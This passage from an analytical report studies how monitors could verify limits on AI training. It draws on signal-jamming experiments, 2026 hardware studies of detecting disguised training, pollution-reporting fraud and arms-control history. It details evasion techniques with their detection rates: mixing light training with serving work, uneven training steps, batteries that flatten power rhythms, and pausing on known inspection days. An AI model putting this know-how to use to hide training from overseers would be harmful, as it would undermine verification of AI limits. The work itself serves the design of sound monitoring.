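| Predicted effort, ability visible | 0 | 0 |
| Observed effort, ability visible | 4.17 | 5.60 |
| Rise in the later wage offer for each unit of visible effort | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Managers in Erfurt worked harder when employers could see their ability, which is the reverse of the prediction. (The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the experiment had lost three of its 16 groups to computer problems.) The last row suggests why. When employers could tell effort from ability, managers could use effort to show that they would also work hard in the second period, which is signalling rather than jamming, and employers paid extra for it. Koch and colleagues removed this motive by making effort worthless to employers and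 leaving out the second period of work, and the predicted pattern then appeared.

The effects of the two motives do not simply add up. Managers in Erfurt with hidden ability had both reasons to work, yet they put in only about half as much effort as their counterparts in Bonn and London. Irlenbusch and Sliwka suspect that showing willingness comes more naturally than faking ability.

If so, some data centre operators might put more effort into good conduct that a monitor can see, such as inviting inspectors to re-run their workloads, than into secret tampering. But effort in the Erfurt experiment benefited the employer as well as the manager, so the finding probably applies only to operators that want the agreement to last.

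### Entrants who stayed out

In *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* (2022), Andrew Kloosterman had laboratory subjects play an entry game based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model of an incumbent and an entrant. The game could go on indefinitely. The entrant did not know whether demand was high and could see only its own profit, not the incumbent's price. When demand was high, the incumbent could set a predatory price that gave the entrant a loss, making the market look worse than it was.

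Kloosterman ran three treatments that differed in the discount factor, the weight that players give to future earnings. Jamming should become more attractive as that weight rises, because the incumbent gives up profit now to be alone in the market later. In the earlier example based on Rasmusen's model, jamming is worthwhile only if the next period counts at least two-thirds as much as the present one. As predicted, incumbents jammed more when the future counted more, and the outcome was less efficient. A government that expects a lead in AI to last for decades resembles a patient incumbent, so it would have a strong motive to tamper.

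Entrants also made a mistake that the theory does not predict. They sometimes stayed out of the market when they should have entered, even though the incumbent had not jammed. They may have been over-suspicious, with the knowledge that someone could be distorting their results leading them to distrust undistorted results too. A monitor with the same habit would distrust clean readings from compliant sites.

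The comparison with a monitor is weaker than it looks. Incumbents in this game have a reason to jam only when demand is high, so an entrant who suspects jamming after a loss should think high demand more likely and be more willing to enter. An entrant who stays out may trust the poor result too much or may fear what the incumbent will do next, and only the fear resembles a monitor's distrust. Caution would also explain the mistake, because an entrant who stays out can't lose money. A monitor has no equally safe choice, since it can be wrong whether or not it makes an accusation. If entering a market corresponds to investigating a site, as in the earlier comparison with Rasmusen's model, then mistakenly staying out corresponds to missing a violation.

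Koch and colleagues found a more direct sign of over-suspicion in their experiment. Employers were asked afterwards how much effort managers had made, and their average guess was 9.38, while the true figure was 6.96. Yet the same employers had been about right, on average, when they estimated ability from particular results. Officials who overestimate how much cheating goes on may likewise judge individual cases quite well.

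### Observers who misjudge the distortion

Observers did less well in other experiments. In *Signal jamming models of fraudulent misreporting and economic prospects* (Kluger and Slezak, 2018), managers published reports that could be false, and investors then bid for shares. In theory, every manager exaggerates by the same amount, up to the highest possible report, and investors subtract that amount. In the experiment, managers did not always exaggerate, and investors did not always correct for exaggeration.

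Managers exaggerated more often, and by larger amounts, when their true results were poor. This narrows the gap shareholders see between good and bad results, as in the power-meter example, where violators with more to hide concealed more.

Shareholders also corrected high reports more in booms than in busts, although managers' reporting strategies were the same in both. If good results are more common in a boom, high reports are more likely to be true then and should be corrected less. The shareholders' suspicion seems to have depended on the economic climate instead of the managers' behaviour.

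In the experiment in Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls*, reporters wanted to appear well informed. Evaluators had difficulty learning the reporters' strategies, even though they compared each report with what had actually happened. Many reports were truthful even when telling the truth was not in the reporters' interest, which supports the earlier worry that compliant operators would refuse to tamper with a treaty instrument while violators went ahead.

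*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders, whose preferences the receiver did not know, sent messages about a quantity the receiver cared about. The senders consistently exaggerated, they did so more with experience, and communication broke down. Their private motives may be the reason, as the models of reporting bias would suggest. But the senders were also competing with each other, and they sent messages instead of altering a measurement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of motives.

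### From students to governments

The employers studied by Koch and colleagues had several advantages over a monitor of AI training. They knew the range of possible abilities and exactly what effort cost, whereas a monitor would have to estimate how much prohibited training is plausible and what hiding it costs. High ability was also as common as low ability in the experiment, but violations may be rare, which would make the monitor's task different.

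The managers also had no lawful activity in which to hide their efforts. If the result had included a third component, unrelated to the other two and as variable as ability, and managers' efforts had varied as much as before, the best weight on the reading would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.37. The remaining share of the initial uncertainty would have risen from 42% to 63%. This model of commercial cover is optimistic for the observer, because it assumes that the observer knows how variable the lawful work is and that nobody adjusts that work to help hide the managers' efforts.

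The stakes were small, with students in the hidden-ability treatment earning about €11 or £12 for 80 minutes. Larger stakes might make both sides think harder, but they would also increase the reward for distortion. The instructions called effort a "number" and wages "transfers", and choosing a high number broke no rule. Some states that would gain from tampering with a treaty's meter may still not do it, because tampering breaks the treaty's rules.

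Governments might do better or worse than individuals. They can employ analysts to calculate what the students had to judge intuitively, but they can also persist in a shared mistake for years, as American analysts did before the invasion of Iraq.

Feedback may be the most important difference between the experiment and real monitoring. Employers saw the true ability of every manager they had hired at the end of each round, and within 12 rounds they had halved their loss-making hires. A monitor that clears a violating site may never find out. Mock violations at cooperating data centres would give inspectors some of the same practice if someone told them afterwards which ones they had missed.

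## Tests of hidden training on computing hardware

Theorists who model monitoring assume a level of difficulty for hiding. Researchers have now begun to measure that difficulty for AI training. In three 2026 studies, they recorded or simulated AI chips at work, disguised some of the training as other computing, and counted how often a detector still recognised it.

### Why training has a rhythm

Chips that train a model together alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so their power swings add up across a site. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that each chip works on its own share of the data and then has to synchronise with all the others. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while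 communicating.

Customers' requests, by contrast, arrive at different times and vary in length. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a chip that serves customers switches rapidly between reading prompts, writing answers (which takes less power) and idling. Each step handles a different mix of requests, so the chip's power use has no dominant rhythm. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that training causes repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility, while serving customers does not cause similar ones.

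Training also looks different within a single chip. After the model makes a prediction, the chip works out how to change the model, which takes about twice as much computing as the prediction. It then updates the model. Memory speed limits this last step, so power use dips briefly.

### Three sensors

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using up to eight chips at a time. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Their detector correctly classified 98.2% of all the runs as training or not training. It missed 1.1% of the training runs and mistook 3.1% of the other runs for training.

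For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary workloads, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Their detector sorted the ordinary workloads into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

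Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter for a whole site. They adapted a model of training power from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, and added their own model of serving. The power rhythm of a real training run drifts, for instance when one overheated chip delays all the others, so their detector tracks changes in the rhythm's speed. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of it in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

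| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Counters inside the chip | Probe on one chip's power cables | Simulated site meter |
| Sample | 1,404 runs | 1,610 recordings | 200 traces of each kind per test |
| Length of each observation | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, disguised runs included | 97% accuracy without disguises | At least 96% detection without disguises |
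| Detection of the hardest disguise | 42.6% | 48–88% | 27% of windows |

The site meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third because the averaging smoothed out the rhythm. A meter that reported one average a minute would not show the rhythm at all.

The sensors also differ in how much the monitor has to trust the operator. The operator controls the software that reads the chip's counters, so that software could report false figures unless the hardware prevented it. The monitor could own the probe or the site meter, but a probe needs access to each chip it measures.

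### How well disguises work

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, adding new disguises and then improving the detector in each round. A detector trained only on ordinary work often failed, catching one disguise 6% of the time and another not at all. The passive detector in Hu, Chen and Zhu's theory has the same weakness, since it does not allow for an opponent who adapts. Once the detector was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

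A more realistic test uses a disguise that the detector has not seen. The average detection rate in this test was 95.2% across 18 families. It fell to 92.2% when Rahman and Tajdari added two families that they had designed by studying an earlier version of the detector. One of these two was the hardest family to detect, with a rate of 42.6%. It mixed serving work with a light form of training that changes only a small part of an existing model. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, but that figure is the accuracy over the whole collection.

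Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector evaded it up to 94% of the time until Rahman and Tajdari updated it. A monitor that relied on chip counters would therefore have good reason to keep its detector secret, even if it disclosed the detector's accuracy. The results from the simulated site meter don't depend on secrecy, because Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knew the detector and its alarm threshold.

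Gargiulo and Kulp tested the detector on each of four disguises in turn, after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The exception was again light training mixed with serving work, which it caught 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power raised detection to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule for this disguise, so the higher figure does not show how well the detector would work on a new one.

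Kimpson and colleagues tried eight classes of disguise in 46 settings on the simulated site meter. Their detector caught at least 95% of windows in all but three settings, two with irregular pauses and one with very uneven training steps. A second variant of uneven steps hid 73% of windows, more than any of those three.

A disguise that works against one sensor can stand out on another. Rahman and Tajdari also measured the power that a desktop computer drew from the wall. The computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its AI chip's reported power during ordinary computing, and 180 to 230 watts more with several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. This supports the earlier theoretical result that a second instrument helps most when distorting it takes separate effort.

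### What the disguises cost

The studies measure the loss of training efficiency from hiding in different ways. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found that uneven steps made the model learn less from the same amount of computing, without slowing the chips. The table converts both results into the extra computing needed for the same training. Detection rates in the first four rows are for disguises new to the detector, and those in the last three are for single five-minute windows.

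| Disguise | Still detected | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up part of each step (one chip) | 100% | 39–126% |
| Slowing the chip (one chip) | 100% | 64–72% |
| Mixing with serving work (one chip) | 99–100% | 93–128% |
| Mixing light training with serving work (one chip) | 48–88% | 51–226% |
| Irregular pauses (simulated site) | 76% | 159% |
| Uneven steps, first variant (simulated site) | 45% | 267% |
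| Uneven steps, second variant (simulated site) | 27% | 93% |

The measurements do not follow the theory, in which hiding more always adds more overhead. The first three disguises had high overhead and achieved almost nothing, while at the simulated site the one with the lowest overhead of the three was also the most effective. An informed operator would use only a disguise that worked, so the best current estimate of the overhead of hiding from a site meter is 93%, the figure for the second variant of uneven steps.

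The theory also assumes that the first small amount of hiding requires almost no sacrifice from the operator and that each further amount requires more. Uneven steps did not fit this assumption. In the first variant, every setting except the most extreme hid at most 5% of windows, so the operator had to accept a large sacrifice before it gained any real concealment.

How much a 93% increase in training time matters depends on the size of the run. A run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs roughly 30,000 chip-days, or three days on 10,000 chips. With the disguise it would take about six days, which would hardly discourage a government. A run a thousand times larger would go from about 10 months to 19 on 100,000 chips, and the violator might lose its lead as a result. In the earlier model of monitoring against hiding, doubling the cost of hiding halves the monitoring needed to deter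 the same gain. The slowdown therefore helps a monitor more against very large runs than against those just over the limit.

Serving real customers could make some disguises much cheaper than they look. Gargiulo and Kulp treated the serving work in their mixed disguises as a decoy with no value of its own. A commercial operator could use real customers' requests instead, so the chips would still earn money even though mixing would delay the training.

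The 93% and 267% figures also come from a very small model, which Kimpson and colleagues trained on a single chip. It had 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whereas the largest models that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the 93% to 81%. For the other variant, a standard formula predicted an overhead of 163%, below the measured 267%. The same formula gives anything from 53% to 184%, depending on how noisy the learning process is, so the overhead for a frontier model could be quite different.

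### How evidence builds up over a run

The best disguise hid training from the detector in 73% of five-minute windows. If windows were independent, the monitor would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.73¹⁰) of at least one alarm in ten windows, or 50 minutes.

A single alarm is weak evidence of hidden training, however. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window and 288 windows in a day, a compliant site would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day. The monitor therefore has to count alarms. It could, for example, flag a site only after ten or more in a day.

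| Share of windows that set off an alarm | Expected alarms in a day | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (compliant site) | 3 | 0.08% |
| 2% | 6 | 7% |
| 5% | 14 | 91% |
| 27% | 78 | over 99.9% |

If the windows were independent, a detector that missed hidden training in 95% of them would still catch most runs within a day. Longer observation would help detect runs that were disguised even better. Over 30 days, a run that set off an alarm in only 2% of windows would produce about 173 alarms, compared with 86 at a compliant site. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

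Real windows are not independent, because a run keeps much the same rhythm all day and the same jobs often run beside it. If a run is hard to detect in one window, it probably will be in the next. In an extreme case, the detector might catch the same 27% of runs in every window and never catch the rest. Its average detection rate would still be 27%, but it would catch no more runs in a month than in five minutes.

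The simulation falls between these extremes. Kimpson and colleagues followed 200 runs for a day under each variant of uneven steps, using the running test described earlier, which has an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Under the first variant, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Under the second, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For some of these runs, the detector flagged only 1% to 7% of windows. Nearly all of the remaining 13% were the runs, mentioned earlier, in which the evidence did not grow on average, so longer observation would not reliably catch them.

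The 87% detection rate is an average over simulated runs with randomly chosen rhythms. An operator that knew in advance which runs were hard to detect would choose those and escape detection more than 13% of the time.

### Mixing training with other work

In the earlier theory of dilution, a violator that halves its share of a site's chips also halves the total evidence it leaves. The simulation seems more favourable to the monitor, because the detector still caught every run when the main training run was only 20% of the computing load. But for both sensors that watched individual chips, the hardest disguise to detect was a form of mixing.

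The results differ partly because the studies combined training with other work in different ways. At the simulated site, other jobs ran alongside the training, which kept a steady rhythm. On the single chip, training and serving took turns. The most recognisable part of training filled only about 1% of each five-second recording, so it hardly affected measurements averaged over the whole recording. Searching for that brief event restored most of the detection, so much of the problem came from the averaging, which a monitor can change.

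The simulation does not rule out dilution at a large site, though, because it tested no share below 20%, and in theory dilution is most worrying at much smaller shares. In the earlier example, the violator used between 0.04% and 4% of a site's chips. The power spectrum measures how much power use varies at each frequency, and the strength of a rhythm in it grows with the square of the run's share. At 1% of the load, the rhythm would be 400 times weaker than at 20%.

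Another problem is that the detector may have been responding partly to the remaining 80%, which Kimpson and colleagues filled with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs that have rhythms of their own. In a separate test with other detectors, they mixed training equally with unrelated work and caught every run. That is better evidence that mixing fails to hide training when training is half the load, but the result for smaller shares is still uncertain.

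The low detection rates on individual chips may exaggerate the danger from large runs. Rahman and Tajdari caught 99.6% to 100% of disguised training that used several chips together, because the data the chips exchanged gave the detector more evidence. Light training of an existing model usually takes far less computing than training a new one. An agreement that limited only very large runs might therefore allow light training, but monitors would have to detect it if the agreement also restricted improvements to existing models.

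### Innocent computing that looks like training

The site meter detects training by its rhythm, but other work can have a rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues tested five other loads on three detectors that had perfectly separated training from serving. The loads included customers' requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, and the cycle of a chip's own power management. Each detector classified each load as training at least 97% of the time.

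Some of these would matter less at a large site. For example, the power-management cycles of separate chips would not line up, so they would partly cancel. Regular commercial work is a more serious problem, because a company could produce a steady cycle by processing a large batch of documents overnight or by setting aside a group of servers just to read prompts.

Innocent work with a training-like rhythm can make most of the running test's alarms false. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 sites are in violation. If every violator used the best disguise, the test would flag about 44 of them and one compliant site after a day, so 98% of its alarms would be genuine. If 5% of compliant sites also ran such innocent work, the test would flag about 48 more sites, and fewer than half of its alarms would be genuine. Watching for longer would not help, because these sites would keep setting off the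 alarm.

Chip counters have a similar problem. With a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, a compliant site with 10,000 chips would have about 300 flagged at any time. Rahman and Tajdari note that a monitor could raise the threshold, but would then miss more training. A cruder rule based on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic would do much worse, since 35% of their non-training configurations in a separate test had a ratio typical of training.

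Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a monitor could keep a list of rhythms with innocent causes at each site, as physicists searching for gravitational waves do for interference from their own instruments. The monitor would need access to the site to compile the list, and an operator who knew its contents could try to disguise training as one of the listed rhythms.

The monitor also can't learn much about a run's size from its rhythm. If the agreement allows small training runs or fine-tuning, the monitor must determine whether a detected run exceeds the limit. Measuring total energy, the obvious method, constrains the amount of computing only weakly, as Kimpson and colleagues showed in their work on hidden computing.

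### Missing measurements and batteries

Nobody has yet tested the site-meter method on a real data centre. Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements, but they note that data from the newest data centres are not public. The model of serving has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues have not compared it with measured power use. If real serving is more rhythmic than their model assumes, the alarm threshold would have to rise and the detector would miss more training.

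Power measured during training can also differ from the simulation. In a power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the largest drops came about every 22 seconds. The simulated detector searches only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss this 22-second cycle, although it might find a faster one in the same run. A five-minute window would contain only about 14 of the slower cycles, so the monitor would need longer windows to follow them. Larger drops should be easier to detect, and Jensen and colleagues report that power can fall by 80% when chips communicate, while the simulation assumes an average drop of about 30%.

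*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) releases detailed power measurements from fine-tuning and serving, whereas earlier researchers often did not publish theirs. These measurements could show how often ordinary serving triggers a false alarm, but testing the whole method would still require a meter at a site where many chips train together.

The single-chip recordings also have gaps in coverage. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update of the model, but a five-second sample of a large run might not contain one. In their serving tests, the model only processed prompts and did not generate answers. Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers that handle many users at once. Neither study therefore shows how often a busy commercial service would set off an alarm.

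Batteries could defeat a site meter even if all the simulated results held up. A battery between the chips and the meter can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute, so the meter records a steady power draw. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that spreads sudden changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more, which would flatten a one-second cycle. They designed it to protect the grid, since large power swings can damage generators and have led authorities to refuse some new data centres.

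Honest operators therefore have a good reason to install such batteries, so a monitor could infer little from their presence. The batteries also don't slow the training. An operator would have to pay for the equipment, its wear and some lost energy, but would avoid the 93% increase in computing. Where batteries are available, hiding training could cost much less than the tests of disguises suggest.

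The monitor could respond by placing its meter between the battery and the chips, or by measuring the power flowing in and out of the battery, which has to follow the rhythm of the training. This is fairly simple if one large battery serves the whole site, but if each rack of chips has its own battery, the monitor needs a meter in every rack. An 80-megawatt site with 100-kilowatt racks might need up to 800 meters instead of one, and its operator would have to let the monitor much closer to the chips.

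## Records from regulated industries and arms agreements

Hardware tests measure how well a disguise works, but not how often people with money or security at stake would use one. A coffee price war, air-pollution data and past arms agreements offer some evidence on that, but it is limited because people who hide something try not to leave a record of it.

### A price war over coffee

In October 1971 Procter & Gamble began selling Folgers, the leading ground coffee in the western United States, in Cleveland as a test market. General Foods' Maxwell House had nearly 45% of sales there. Over the next three years Procter & Gamble expanded to Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Syracuse, and General Foods responded with coupons, advertising and discounts to shops. Bolton and colleagues propose that this was signal jamming, in which the discounts kept Procter & Gamble from learning how well Folgers would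 sell under normal conditions.

Most of the evidence comes from *In the Matter of General Foods Corporation* (1984), in which the US Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint of attempted monopoly. Two General Foods executives testified that they had wanted to delay Folgers' expansion. In an internal plan, General Foods predicted that an immediate defence would hold Folgers to 10% of eastern sales instead of 20%. Procter & Gamble, which owned Folgers, suspected this motive. In a memo of November 1975, Folgers expected a milder response once it stopped testing, because there would be "no motivation to cloud our test results and discourage our expansion".

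A company that understands this can correct for it, as the predation model assumes. By April 1974 Folgers had 9% of sales in Philadelphia. If its managers had known General Foods' estimate, they could have added ten percentage points to get 19%, close to the 20% they were aiming for in Cleveland.

Procter & Gamble could see, however, that Maxwell House was mailing 50-cent coupons against its own 35-cent ones. Bolton and colleagues call open price cuts like these "signal jamming" and secret ones "test-market predation," so their case does not involve a hidden action.

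General Foods also had reason to offer the discounts even if it was not trying to spoil a test. It expected Maxwell House to earn $15.5 million in the third year if it defended itself at once, and $8 million if it did nothing. General Foods might well have made the same choice against a rival that was not running a test. The head of the Maxwell House division also wanted Procter & Gamble to see that General Foods would not give way as Scott Paper had in an earlier contest. If that was the purpose, Folgers' poor sales accurately reflected the resistance it would meet elsewhere, so there was no distortion to correct.

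Supermarkets had their own reasons to sell Maxwell House cheaply. In *Retail Featuring as an Entry or Mobility Barrier in Manufacturing*, Nelson and Hilke (1986) quote an industry expert who testified that the big Philadelphia chains had used it as a loss leader, a product priced to bring in customers, well before Folgers arrived. Maxwell House often cost shoppers no more than Folgers, even though shops paid more for it. The two economists had worked on the FTC's case against General Foods, so they had little reason to play down the company's part in the low prices.

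Syracuse should help separate these explanations, because Maxwell House held back there at first. Folgers took 27% of sales in less than a year, compared with 15% in its first year in Cleveland, so the heavier defence probably reduced its earlier results. But Folgers had also replaced free samples with discounts to shops, and these discounts were four to five times the usual size. Syracuse was also still a test market, so a company intent on spoiling tests should have fought as hard there as anywhere else.

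Folgers did not begin its wider eastern expansion until October 1977. Bolton and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the distorted tests, while the FTC points to a freeze in Brazil that raised the cost of coffee and unsettled prices. Seeing whether the discounts stopped once the testing did would have been the best check on the jamming theory, but the freeze ruined that check.

Even the prices are disputed. The judge who first heard the case found that in seven of eight quarters, Maxwell House had sold in Pittsburgh below its average variable cost (roughly, the cost it could have avoided by producing less). Bolton and colleagues rely on findings of this kind. The FTC rejected the judge's findings because the judge had counted all promotional spending in the period when General Foods paid for it, although the benefits might last for years. The FTC dismissed the case because it found that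 Maxwell House had no realistic prospect of a monopoly, so it never had to decide whether the discounts had spoiled the tests.

The investigators had internal memos, sworn testimony from both companies and more than 12,000 pages of transcript. A monitor would have the same difficulty proving motive, with much less evidence, if it suspected a data centre of taking on extra customers to obscure its readings.

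### False reports and well-timed pollution

Air pollution gives cleaner evidence, because researchers can often compare the official readings with something the polluter does not control.

For years Chinese cities reported their own air quality, and the central government judged local officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", on which a pollution index stood at 100 or below. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined the daily reports for 2001 to 2010. Accurate reports should show about as many days just above 100 as just below it, so too few days just above and too many just below suggest that officials altered borderline readings. About half of the cities showed this pattern. Suspicious reports were also more common on days when they would have been hardest for outsiders to notice.

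The hidden action is false reporting. A break in the data does not prove that any particular city lied, because officials could in principle have cut pollution on borderline days, though few could have controlled it that precisely. Only about half of the cities stood out, so no single correction would have suited every city's reports.

In the 2010s China installed automatic air pollution monitors that sent their readings straight to the central government. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the switch, using 654 comparisons based on the date each city automated. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in actual pollution. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had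 left out about 26% of the particles. Some of the jump could come from differences between the old and new instruments, so 26% is best read as an upper estimate of the falsification.

The automatic monitors could also reveal cheating that the earlier test would miss. If a city lowered every reading by the same percentage, the whole distribution would shift, leaving no break at 100.

Residents had apparently not corrected for the false reports. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring was automated, which would be surprising if people had already been adjusting for the underreported pollution. Publicity about the new monitors might explain part of the rise, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the simplest jamming models, in which the observer learns as much from a distorted reading as from an accurate one.

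In the United States, many particle monitors have run only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found that air pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weekly patterns in traffic and industry cannot explain the difference, because a six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time. The cause was a temporary reduction on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some helped coordinate the reductions.

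In this case the instruments were accurate, and polluters timed their activity to avoid them, so nobody had to falsify anything. The effect was far smaller than in China. That would be expected if changing a number is easier than cutting emissions, but the two countries' rules and penalties also differed in many other ways.

A violator could hide a prohibited training run by pausing it whenever measurements were due. If a monitor measured a data centre one day in six on a known schedule, pausing on those days would make the run take 20% longer, and no reading would show the training. That is much less of a burden than the 93% extra computing that the best disguise required in simulations. If the monitor instead chose one day in six at random, without warning, and always recognised training on the days it measured, it would miss a 30-day run only 0.4% of the time. Continuous metering would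 prevent this form of evasion entirely.

### Which technologies states have agreed to limit

With arms agreements, states may not agree to any monitoring in the first place. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that whether they agree depends heavily on two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert civilian equipment to military use. A monitor needs more information to detect a violation when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, inspectors who come to check one thing will also see many other things.

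Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Some of these changed over time, so the analysis covers 29 episodes.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements with several kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, relying on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
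| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

They call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone", where a monitor needs intrusive inspections and the inspected state has the most to lose from them. The only agreement they find there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system.

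Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limits in the SALT talks. Better spy satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence analysts stressed the differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

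Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. A decade later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Bad relations alone cannot explain the failure, because the two governments signed the SALT II agreement on missiles in June 1979, while the first of these talks was making little progress.

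The rest of the table is less convincing. Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects in the two mixed corners, so success and failure there both fit the theory. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failed missile freeze of 1964 both count in its favour. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support too, because it is so hard to verify. They also coded the cases knowing how each negotiation had ended. The comparison of rockets with spacecraft is good evidence that distinguishability matters, but the table has only two episodes in one corner and five in another, too few to estimate how likely an agreement is for a new technology.

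### Weapons work under civilian cover

Agreements can also fail after states have signed them. The Treaty of Versailles limited what German factories could make after the First World War, and Allied inspectors had extensive access. Germany argued that it needed the factories to earn money for reparations. Inspectors had to separate general-purpose machines from machines for making weapons, but many could do both. According to a historian whom Vaynman and Volpe cite, the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work.

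The Soviet Union hid weapons work in civilian industry on a much larger scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing biological weapons, but it allows work for peaceful and protective purposes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the Soviet government set up Biopreparat shortly after signing the convention. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medical products. It did some of that work, but it also ran a network of institutes and factories that developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. The whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

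Western governments saw parts of this at the time. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American agencies concluded that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, which settled the matter in favour of the American view 15 years after the outbreak.

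But the laboratory belonged to the army. Western agencies suspected the military sites, but they did not grasp how much of the programme was inside Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Analysts later made the opposite mistake over Iraq, where they inferred weapons that were not there.

In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, one of the visitors, recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some laboratories. At one site, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. The Soviet government denied it, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme the following year.

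The visits show that inspectors can recognise weapons work in a civilian building when they know roughly what to look for. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could have found it unaided, because Pasechnik had already told the British what the institutes did. The institutes' civilian cover had largely worked for about 15 years before that. A prohibited training run would probably need far fewer people and far less time, so a monitor could not count on a defector coming forward before the run ended.

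### Where AI computing belongs

In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe briefly code some technologies that they left out of the main study. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. They left these two out because neither is a weapon in itself. States had also never seriously tried to limit them by treaty, so counting them as failures would have overstated the support for the theory.

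Vaynman and Volpe are equally pessimistic about AI, because military systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code, and states will not want to reveal their algorithms. They suggest that agreements could restrict how states use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

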